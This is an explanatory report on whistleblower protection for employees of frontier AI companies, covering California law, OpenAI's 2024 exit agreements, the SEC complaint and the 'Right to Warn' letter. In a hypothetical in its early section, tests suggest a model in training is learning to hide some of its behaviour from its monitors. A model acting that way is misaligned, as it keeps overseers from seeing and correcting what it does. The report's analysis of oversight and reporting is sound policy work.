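# Whistleblower protections for frontier AI employees, and why people who disagree about AI risk support them

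## What is whistleblower protection, and why does ordinary law fit AI companies badly?

A whistleblower is a person inside an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger there to someone able to act on it. Whistleblower protection is law that forbids the employer to punish that person for the report. Lawyers call such punishment retaliation, and it takes many forms besides dismissal. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum standards for the member states, lists fifteen forms of retaliation, including demotion, a bad reference, blacklisting across an industry and referral to a psychiatrist. Such laws exist because employees often notice wrongdoing well before the public or the government does, and fewer of them will come forward if they could lose their jobs for it.

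American whistleblower law developed piecemeal. Congress passed the Whistleblower Protection Act for federal employees in 1989, and Katyal (2018), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, counted more than fifty other federal statutes that protect whistleblowers, some of which cover private companies. Many are specific to particular industries. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, lists laws for nuclear energy (1978), airlines (2000) and Wall Street (2010). As the legal research group LawAI explains in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, no federal statute protects private-sector staff outside the industries and subjects Congress has singled out. Staff at AI companies therefore depend mostly on state law.

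### What a protection law has to settle

Anyone drafting a whistleblower protection law must decide who may report, what they may report, to whom, how sure they must be, and what they can recover if the employer retaliates.

Whistleblower protection centres on employees, but AI companies also hire contractors for safety work such as red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws. Some also give access to outside evaluators, independent organisations that test or review their models. A law limited to employees leaves all these people unprotected. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends covering them, along with board members, job applicants, former staff and colleagues who help a whistleblower. However, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group the state's governor appointed, warned that broader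 coverage might require companies to build extra reporting channels and legal frameworks for people they don't employ.

The main choice about what kinds of reports to protect is whether to cover only violations of law or dangers more generally. Some statutes protect employees only when they report that their employer is breaking a rule. Others, such as Illinois's general whistleblower law, also protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not any rule forbids it. Most of the difficulty with applying whistleblower law to AI companies comes from this choice.

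Insiders seldom have all the facts, so a law that protected only reports that later proved correct would protect few people, and nobody could know in advance whether they were covered. Californian and European law instead use a test of reasonable belief. Ganz and Koch describe this test as whether a reasonable person with similar expertise, in the same circumstances, would have believed the same thing. A report that meets the test stays protected even if it turns out to be wrong.

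The remedy is usually a right to sue the employer or complain to an agency, for money or for the job back. Some federal statutes also offer a financial reward for the tip. The burden of proof matters a great deal because an employer will rarely admit in writing that it fired someone for a report. Ganz and Koch recommend that the employee first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The employer would then have to prove, by the heavier standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

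The law distinguishes three channels for reporting a concern. An internal report goes to someone within the company, such as a manager, a compliance office or the board. It puts no secrets at risk and may get a fault fixed quickly, but the person who receives it may be responsible for the fault. An external report goes to a public authority, such as a regulator or a state attorney general. The authority is more independent, but it can do little with a report on an AI model if nobody on its staff understands the technology. A public report goes to the press or directly to the public, and it reaches everyone, including competitors and anyone who wants to copy a dangerous capability.

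Legal protection is weakest for employees who disclose information to the public. Ganz and Koch describe protection for public disclosure as "unprecedented in the US" and advise American legislators against including it. The European Union protects public disclosure under certain conditions, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report within a set time, or when the employee reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent.

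### How employers can keep staff quiet

Whistleblower laws limit a strong default called at-will employment. In California, where most of the companies that build the most capable AI models have their headquarters, *CA Labor Code § 2922* (Justia, 2024) allows a job with no fixed term to be ended "at the will of either party on notice to the other". The employer needs no good reason to dismiss someone, so an employee with a concern has to consider that raising it could end the job. At-will status is no defence against most retaliation claims, as the employers' association CalChamber tells its readers in *May I fire someone based on at-will status?*, but a retaliation claim needs a law that protects the report in question. The stakes are higher for foreign staff whose visas depend on their jobs, because they may have to leave the country before a court hears their case.

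Confidentiality agreements add to the pressure by forbidding employees to disclose any non-public information about the company. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, former OpenAI employee William Saunders distinguishes this information from trade secrets, which are facts about how a system works that would let another organisation copy it. Confidential information also includes internal discussions and safety systems that give the company no advantage over competitors. A warning about a danger may therefore breach the agreement without revealing a trade secret.

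Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against genuine whistleblowers because they find that enforcement would harm the public, but employees cannot count on that beforehand. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) argues that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage people even where the lawsuit would fail. This seems right, because an employee who would probably win still has to pay a lawyer and wait. A company can therefore silence staff without intending to, by using a broadly worded standard agreement.

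A non-disparagement agreement goes further, because it forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based only on public facts. A former employee bound by one could not safely argue that the company's published safety policy is too weak.

The last lever is vested equity, meaning shares or share-like units that an employee has already earned. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. These figures are only a rough guide. A threat to vested equity puts at risk what an employee has earned over years of work, whereas dismissal ends future pay. OpenAI's exit papers, which became a public scandal in 2024, combined this threat with both kinds of agreement.

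### California's general rule

California's main whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, applies across all industries. The text published by FindLaw forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for giving information to a public agency or the police, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. The statute also bars employers from adopting policies that prevent such reports and from punishing employees who refuse to take part in a violation.

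The section is broad in several respects. It covers employees whose employer suspects they have reported something or are about to. It also applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job, which matters for safety researchers because their job is to look for faults. In some other states, an employer can argue that a researcher who reported a fault was only doing their job and so made no protected disclosure.

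The remedies are more modest. An employer that retaliates may have to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages and penalties, according to *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a workplace notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office. The statute caps the civil penalty at $10,000 per employee for each violation, and a court may add attorney's fees. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, LawAI calls the penalty meagre and doubts it would deter a company with revenue above $500 million, though damages in a private lawsuit could be higher.

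Section 1102.5 also has an exception that directly affects technology companies. It does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has softened this a little by giving immunity to a person who passes a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

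### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose a researcher at an AI company in California is following a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. Early tests suggest the model is learning to hide some of its behaviour from the people who monitor it. The researcher concludes that finishing the run without better safeguards would be dangerous and tells a manager, who listens but lets the run continue. The researcher then writes to the state Attorney General.

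The researcher is an employee, the manager and the Attorney General are both proper recipients under section 1102.5, and the belief in the danger is reasonable. But no statute or regulation forbids the training run, so the information discloses no violation. The section therefore protects neither the letter to the Attorney General nor the conversation with the manager, since the same test applies to internal reports. The law can perversely protect an employee who reasonably but mistakenly suspects the company of underpaying overtime, but not a researcher who is right about a catastrophe.

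Other laws might still help, but they are not much use to someone deciding today whether to write the letter. Courts in many states have held that employers may not fire someone for a reason that violates clearly established public policy, and a court might count public safety as such a policy. LawAI says even lawyers often cannot predict whether this doctrine will apply. California also protects reports of unsafe working conditions, but these concern the safety of the employees themselves. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find that the company had broken some broad criminal statute.

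The gap matters less in older industries. The groups that sponsored SB 53, the AI safety law that California enacted in September 2025, explained why in a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In an industry that has long been regulated, a safety hazard is likely to break an existing rule, so a statute that protects reports of violations will cover reports of most dangers. An airline mechanic who learns of a skipped inspection can point to the rule that required it. AI developers have had few such rules, and they set many of their standards themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy, which may pose a clear risk without breaking any law. SB 53 has since narrowed the gap for some staff. General anti-retaliation laws in various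 other states have the same limit as section 1102.5, according to a Bloomberg Government commentary, *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

### What insiders can see

The gap matters largely because outsiders cannot spot the same dangers for themselves. In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote that the companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how adequate their protective measures are, and how great the risks of different harms are. Published information was thin at the time. Major developers averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about how they reduce those risks in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores them on what they disclose.

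Unpublished test results are the clearest example of what staff can see. They may also know that a company has cut a safeguard short. Luskin mentions employees who complained to the press that OpenAI had rushed the testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. Staff may also work with models that nobody outside the company has heard of. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say that OpenAI finished the main phase of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, an early model trained to reason at length, secret for about ten months.

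Yet Buck and Anders think the insiders' lead is smaller than people suppose, partly because competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training them. Their median guess is that a job inside an AI company would teach a well-connected outside researcher about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. They are unsure of the figure, and it measures how useful inside knowledge generally is to a researcher. A whistleblower law is for rarer cases, in which one suppressed test result could matter more than everything else an employee knows. Buck and Anders also expect the lead to grow again if one company pulls far ahead, for instance by using its own AI systems to speed up its research. That company would then be under less pressure to release anything.

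Some supporters of stronger protection expect AI companies to hide dangers when money is at stake, and think employees are among the few people who could reveal those dangers. Others want AI to have the routine oversight that other risky industries already have, including a safe way to report problems, and don't accuse the companies of anything in particular.

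## What did OpenAI's exit agreements require, and how were they undone?

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and told them they could lose their vested equity if they refused. The agreements also barred anyone who signed from mentioning them, so few outsiders knew. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the practice on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) and published many of the documents in Vox five days later.

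### What a departing employee had to sign

OpenAI staff often received most of their expected pay as equity. Because the company was private, they had to wait to sell their units until a tender offer, an occasional event at which a company lets current and former staff sell. This gave OpenAI leverage over people for years after they left.

When employees joined OpenAI, they signed papers that required them to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving or lose their vested units. A general release is ordinarily a waiver of the right to sue over things that happened during the job, so even someone who read the papers closely would have had little reason to expect more than that. The separation letter they received on leaving repeated the condition that, to keep any vested units, they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days".

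The release went much further than a waiver. The 2024 post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces the main clauses. Adam Scholl co-wrote it for LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The employee agreed never to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way likely to harm its reputation. The employee also agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever", and Piper reported that even admitting the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who broke these promises was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

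Another clause forbade interference with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers and investors. Scholl and his co-author took this to cover almost anything that might hurt the business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been subject to one of the agreements, thought it only stopped people from stealing business relationships. Scholl and his co-author added a note to their post admitting that he might be right.

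A contract normally needs "consideration", meaning something of value that each side gives the other, but OpenAI offered employees only equity they had already earned in exchange for signing.

Employees often had less than sixty days to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. A company representative refused one employee's request for another week. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was warned that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

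Most people gave in. When one person hired a lawyer and held out, the company stopped threatening to cancel the units and warned instead that people who refused to sign "will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". They would still own their equity but might never be able to sell it. The incorporation documents of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could take part in a tender offer. They also allowed OpenAI to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

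The ban on criticism seems to be older than the threat to equity. Scholl and his co-author trace the ban to at least 2017. A former employee from that year, when OpenAI was purely a non-profit, commented under their post that there had been no equity to threaten. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mostly forecasting how AI would develop. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence, AI that is generally smarter than people. On 11 May he disclosed on LessWrong that he had refused to sign the exit papers and was giving up equity that accounted for about 85% of his family's net worth.

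That percentage is the best figure for what he risked, because it comes from him. The dollar amounts, about $1.7 million to $2 million, are press estimates, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI. The percentage also shows the pressure on him better than the dollar amount does.

Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future" but was not yet sure what he would say. He had no particular secret to reveal. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him, so refusing to sign the exit agreement only kept him free to criticise OpenAI without using inside information.

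Kokotajlo may not have lost his vested equity in the end. Piper at first reported that he had to give it up, but OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity. According to AIWI, the company contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of her article. It later told former employees that they would keep their vested units whether or not they had signed the exit agreement.

Kokotajlo seems to have been the first person to tell the public what refusing to sign could cost. He was probably not the first to refuse, although some accounts describe him that way. Several people who left earlier have reported that they never signed, in at least one case because OpenAI never offered them the agreement.

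### What the executives said and what they had signed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity, said the company had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon told staff that his team had noticed the provision about a month earlier, and he took the blame for how long it had remained.

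The documents in Vox make these statements harder to accept. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, which included the clauses on taking back equity, on 10 April 2023. Kwon had signed a separation letter with the sixty-day condition plainly stated. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement. When Piper asked how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized but did not answer the question.

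Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to know about the clauses, but it does not prove that he read them, because chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. Kwon's position is more awkward because the condition was central to a short letter.

In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much stronger accusation in a court declaration, saying Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" (Fortune, 2025). By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and the declaration accompanied a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The declaration is testimony from a former insider, but the signed documents are firmer evidence.

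### How OpenAI withdrew the terms

Altman's apology dealt with equity but left the ban on criticism in place for people who had already signed. On 22 May, OpenAI went further and told Vox that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual provision, the company also promises not to disparage the employee.

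Former employees then began to receive emails, though it was unclear how many people had received them. Scholl and his co-author estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Only five of them had publicly reported a release, and the two suspected that OpenAI had released some people and left out others. But their estimate came from an incomplete list of former staff, and they later removed several prominent names after those people said they had never signed.

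Piper replied in the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all later told her OpenAI had released them. Everyone she knew of who had signed after 2019 had received a release email, apart from people with mutual agreements, who included OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI staff who now led Anthropic. Some people who had signed before 2019 got no email, but those she knew of could get a release by asking. Piper's evidence seems better than a count of public statements, because people had various reasons to say nothing. One former employee noticed that the email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, and asked OpenAI's permission before telling anyone.

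The legal effect of the emails was also uncertain. Some released the recipient from the ban, while others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, and that intention could change. One signatory, who had since joined METR, an organisation that independently tests AI models, pointed out that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so an email from the company alone might not be enough.

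OpenAI also kept its control over tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it expected this to continue. The assurance did not cover people who refused to sign something or who criticised the company. The legal publication Lawfare, quoted by AIWI, pointed out that OpenAI's promises did not change the law that had let it propose such terms, so any other AI company could still do the same.

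### The complaint to the securities regulator

In June 2024 one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets. Their lawyer sent a follow-up letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July, and it became public after The Washington Post published *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*.

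The complaint concerned the contracts themselves. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding anyone who tries to report possible securities violations to the agency (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns*, 2024). The agency relies on tips from insiders and pays rewards for some of them. If employees stay silent because they fear breaching a contract, the agency never gets their tips, so it would miss much of the harm if it acted only after an employer sued or dismissed somebody.

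The lawyer's letter alleged four faults in OpenAI's agreements. The bans on criticism made no exception for reports to the SEC. Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, so they would have had to reveal themselves to the employer they wanted to report. The agreements were secret even though, according to the letter, they broke securities law. Employees also had to give up any reward the SEC might pay them.

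Such a complaint can succeed without proof that OpenAI's models were dangerous. But the rule protects communication about securities violations, so it would not help a researcher worried about a training run unless the concern also involved something like misleading investors.

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement and to make it tell all past and current employees about the violations and their right to report. Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto, the law firm that brought the case, listed these demands in its statement *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements*. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency.

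No outcome is publicly known. The whistleblowers' lawyer told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not establish whether the SEC had opened an investigation. As of 2026, AIWI knew of no public action. The lack of public action is weak evidence about the merits, because the SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential and can close them without an announcement.

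### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress wrote to Altman three times that summer. In a letter of 22 July 2024, four Democratic senators and one independent asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent bans on criticism. They also asked him to commit to removing any other terms that could penalise staff who spoke up, for example by excluding them from tender offers. Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI would not enforce the bans, with some exceptions, according to NDTV.

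Chuck Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to OpenAI on 1 August asking for its revised contracts and the number of employees who had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. That number could have shown whether the consent requirement affected anyone. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees" in May, according to the Press Herald (2024). This claim is broader than the company's May statement, which had left mutual agreements in force. Grassley later introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

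A week after Grassley's letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan responded to OpenAI's assurance that its employee handbook now allowed reports to any government agency. In a letter of 8 August 2024, they asked which document would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employee's contract. The handbook would do little to reassure an employee whose signed agreement forbade such reports.

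### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's standard severance agreements also contained non-disparagement terms, and a public discussion about them began in July 2024. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded on LessWrong that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them.

Severance agreements usually offer departing employees extra money for signing, and AIWI does not report that Anthropic threatened to take back vested equity. But Anthropic's former staff, like OpenAI's, had to rely on the company's promise not to enforce a contract they had signed.

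Much less is known about other developers. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index scores companies on whether they have publicly stated that their agreements cannot prevent reports about safety. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0. A zero means the company has disclosed no such protection, so its contracts may or may not ban these reports.

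### Did the agreements keep people quiet?

The documents prove that OpenAI could put heavy pressure on former staff. It is much harder to tell how many people kept quiet because of it. OpenAI says it never took back anyone's equity, but that would be true whether everyone ignored the threat or obeyed it.

Former employees' accounts of how much the agreements constrained them are mixed. The person at METR wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions, and that they had assumed the ban did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Signing probably still had some effect, because they wanted companies to see them as someone who keeps their word. They thought confidentiality agreements and informal pressures, such as a company's power to make life harder for a critic's colleagues, did more to hold back criticism. Hilton suspected that some people had felt quite constrained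 and that others had never noticed the clause.

These accounts come only from people who were free to give them. Because the agreement also banned people from mentioning it, outsiders could take a former employee's silence to mean that they had no complaints. Scholl and his co-author worried most about people who had gone on to evaluate AI models or advise governments. They proposed that everyone who was free of the terms should say so publicly, which would make the others' silence more noticeable. Hilton replied that most of these jobs did not involve criticising OpenAI. Even so, a government that relies on an adviser's opinion of OpenAI would want to know that the adviser had promised never to criticise it.

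In at least one clear case, a former employee kept quiet. The person who asked for permission before mentioning the release had wanted to announce it but waited until OpenAI agreed, even though the company had already publicly abandoned the terms. This was a small matter, and I have found no documented case of the agreements suppressing a specific warning about a dangerous model.

 None of the former employees who described their experience under the LessWrong post reported holding one back.

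Some lawyers doubted that the agreements would have stood up in court. They mainly argued that a contract needs consideration, meaning that each side must give something of value, and OpenAI was offering people only what they already owned. The papers employees signed on joining mentioned a general release, but few people would expect that term to include a lifelong ban on criticism. The person at METR had also received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. However, the joining papers might have defined the release more broadly, and a mutual promise not to disparage could have supplied the missing consideration. No court is known to have ruled on OpenAI's terms.

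Even a void clause can deter people who are afraid to test it. Departing employees had to judge the contract within days, often without a lawyer, and faced unlimited damages if they were wrong. The secrecy clause made it risky to discuss the contract with others who had signed.

The tender offers gave OpenAI a further advantage because it could exclude a former employee from a sale without going to court, while the employee would have had to sue to get back in. Even if a lawyer thought the ban on criticism was void, someone with most of their savings in OpenAI units could not be sure the company would let them sell.

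Withdrawing the exit terms also left the ordinary confidentiality agreements in force. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former AI company employees addressed that problem in an open letter.

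## What did the "right to warn" letter ask for, and what did the companies do?

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked the companies to let staff speak about the risks of their work. Eleven signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

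Daniel Kokotajlo organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, who was an engineer at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021. According to AIWI, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig approached Kokotajlo after Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, and represented the group for free. Lessig compared a right to warn to the fire alarms in a school.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have financial reasons to avoid oversight, and have only weak duties to tell governments what they know. They did not trust unusual corporate structures, such as OpenAI's non-profit board, to fix this. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it protects reports of illegal activity, and many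 of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published plan for testing new models for dangerous abilities. If managers gave the testing team too little time, OpenAI would break a public promise but probably no law, and an employee who noticed could complain only to OpenAI.

The letter contained no new revelations and is better read as a request for a rule than as evidence of a hidden danger. The technology newsletter Platformer found one specific complaint in that day's press coverage (*What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, 2024). Kokotajlo had told The New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the agreements might have stopped the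 signatories from saying more. That may be true of some of them, but Nanda wrote that he had nothing in particular to warn about and signed because he thought every company building such powerful systems should guarantee the right.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial". She pointed to an anonymous hotline opened in April and a new board safety committee. She did not say in the statement whether OpenAI accepted the letter's four principles. Google declined to comment.

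### No bans on criticism

The signatories wanted companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to promise not to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". To comply, a company would have to leave such clauses out of new contracts, release everyone bound by old ones, and stop using its control over share sales as a threat.

OpenAI had already begun to do the first two, and Hilton credited it with withdrawing another term, under which staff dismissed for breaching confidentiality could lose vested equity. Share sales were harder to settle. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a CNBC report that, in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity while current employees could sell $10 million. A lower limit for all former employees would not breach the principle, because it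 does not single out critics, but the company sets the limits and can change them.

The request to end bans on criticism was the least disputed of the four. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who sharply criticised the letter, wrote that a narrower request about discussing risk without confidential material would have been "perfectly sufficient". Bans on criticism mainly affect that kind of discussion, since confidentiality agreements already cover discussion that uses confidential material.

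The remaining disagreement is about mutual non-disparagement agreements. The signatories made no exception for them, but OpenAI reported in its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that its agreements contain no non-disparagement clauses except mutual ones in specific cases. Mutual agreements are fairer to the employee than OpenAI's old exit papers because both sides get something, but the public still loses the criticism. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had such an agreement, so the exception may cover some of the people whose criticism would be most informative.

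Meta still enforces a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, once Facebook's director of global public policy. It obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The dispute isn't about AI risk, but it shows that a large AI developer will use such a clause. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute updated its scores for whether companies state that non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. It gave Anthropic and Google 9 out of 10, OpenAI 7, and Meta and xAI 0.

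### An anonymous route to people who can act

The next request was for a "verifiably anonymous" process that current and former employees could use to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Verifiable anonymity is demanding, because employees would need some way to check that nobody could trace a report to them. The company would probably have to hire an outside firm to run the process. It would also have to choose the independent organisation and allow staff to share confidential information with it.

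AI safety concerns are hard to judge from a short anonymous message. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to raise them in ordinary research and launch discussions, because assessing them takes a lot of context. A hotline that lets investigators send questions back to an anonymous reporter solves part of this problem, but it does less for someone on a team of five, whose colleagues could guess who they are from the details.

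OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line, lets staff report by voice or in writing, and the Compliance team can reply without learning who they are. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify them. This is useful, but employees still have to trust that OpenAI's description is accurate.

The route to the board is weaker. Compliance reviews a safety concern with experts and may pass it to senior leadership, an internal safety group or a board committee "as appropriate". OpenAI says this review checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and is not a formal investigation. The researcher in the first section thinks a training run is dangerous, but their manager has listened and carried on. Compliance could find that the right managers had all the facts and close the matter, even if their decision was a bad one. An employee who goes directly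 to the board cannot count on a better reception. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company gave him a formal warning for sending directors a memo about security.

When the letter appeared, Anthropic already had an anonymous line for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the company's own safety rules. An outside provider, NAVEX, runs the reporting tool. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, or to the company's president if they concerned that officer. Both are senior executives, so a report about a decision by the whole leadership would go to people who had taken part in it.

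Companies have gone furthest on access to regulators. OpenAI's policy now lets staff report to any outside authority without telling the company first, and lists the California Attorney General's hotline as an example. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before making such reports.

The independent organisation that the letter asked for is mostly missing. OpenAI's list of outside authorities contains only public bodies. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and Google full marks for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies, and gave OpenAI and Meta none. AIWI runs a partial substitute called Third Opinion, which lets insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. This can help someone decide whether a worry is serious, but the experts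 cannot examine the evidence.

Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to keep an anonymous internal reporting channel for some staff, so this part of the request is no longer entirely voluntary.

### A culture of open criticism

The signatories also asked companies to support open criticism by letting staff raise concerns about risk with the public, the board and regulators, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stayed protected. A company can easily write a rule against firing critics, but it is much harder to stop managers from leaving them out of meetings or passing them over for good projects.

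Achiam thought this culture already existed. He wrote that staff at the leading companies had talked publicly for years about the chance that AI would destroy humanity, and that their leaders had supported them. He said the only red line was sharing confidential information. Mowshowitz welcomed this to the extent that it was true, but doubted that there was only one red line.

The signatures give a little evidence on each side. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, even though the letter disclosed nothing confidential, so they apparently feared consequences for criticism itself. Nanda signed openly and went on to lead a research team at Google DeepMind. These are only five people, and their employers may have differed. Researchers also stay quiet for reasons other than company pressure. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who founded METR, wrote that they hold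 back partly because they want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

In its current policy, OpenAI promises to protect "robust and good faith internal discussion", which is narrower than the public criticism the letter covered. OpenAI also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". A company that makes many difficult judgements needs some rule like this to keep every lost argument from becoming a complaint. But managers could also use it to dismiss a serious warning as an ordinary difference of opinion.

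Outsiders have almost no way to measure the culture. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a call for firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that no major AI company publishes figures on how well its system works. In AIWI's own interviews and anonymous survey, one insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", and another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. AIWI reports that a large share of its interviewees did not know or understand their company's system, but it gives no numbers, so it is hard to know how common these fears are.

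### Telling the public a company's secrets

Most of the dispute concerned the last principle, under which companies would promise not to retaliate against employees who "publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed". For example, a company could not fire or sue an employee for giving a newspaper the results of an internal test, as long as the employee had met the letter's conditions.

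Under those conditions, staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily. Once a company had an adequate anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation, staff should try that process first. Until then, they would remain free to go to the public.

Achiam replied that the policy would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they personally thought right, which he called "obviously crazy", though he accepted that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form. He ignored the letter's conditions, but in June 2024 his description was more accurate than the signatories' defenders acknowledged. No company was known to have a process that met the letter's standard, so a company that adopted the principle then would have let its staff go straight to the press with anything they thought necessary to warn about risk.

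Mowshowitz reports that William Saunders and Ziegler said the provision on public disclosure was meant to get companies to build a procedure that people would actually use. OpenAI and the other companies had little reason to build a good one if they faced no consequences for failing to. Under the letter's terms, a company that disliked public disclosure could make it a last resort by creating the anonymous process.

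This reply leaves a gap because the signatories did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. In practice the employee would decide first, and the company would very likely disagree. European law handles this better by setting deadlines for acting on a report. The signatories also left out a test of reasonable belief, which would at least have ruled out disclosures based on a careless reading of the evidence. Deadlines and a reasonable belief test could both be added without changing the principle's purpose.

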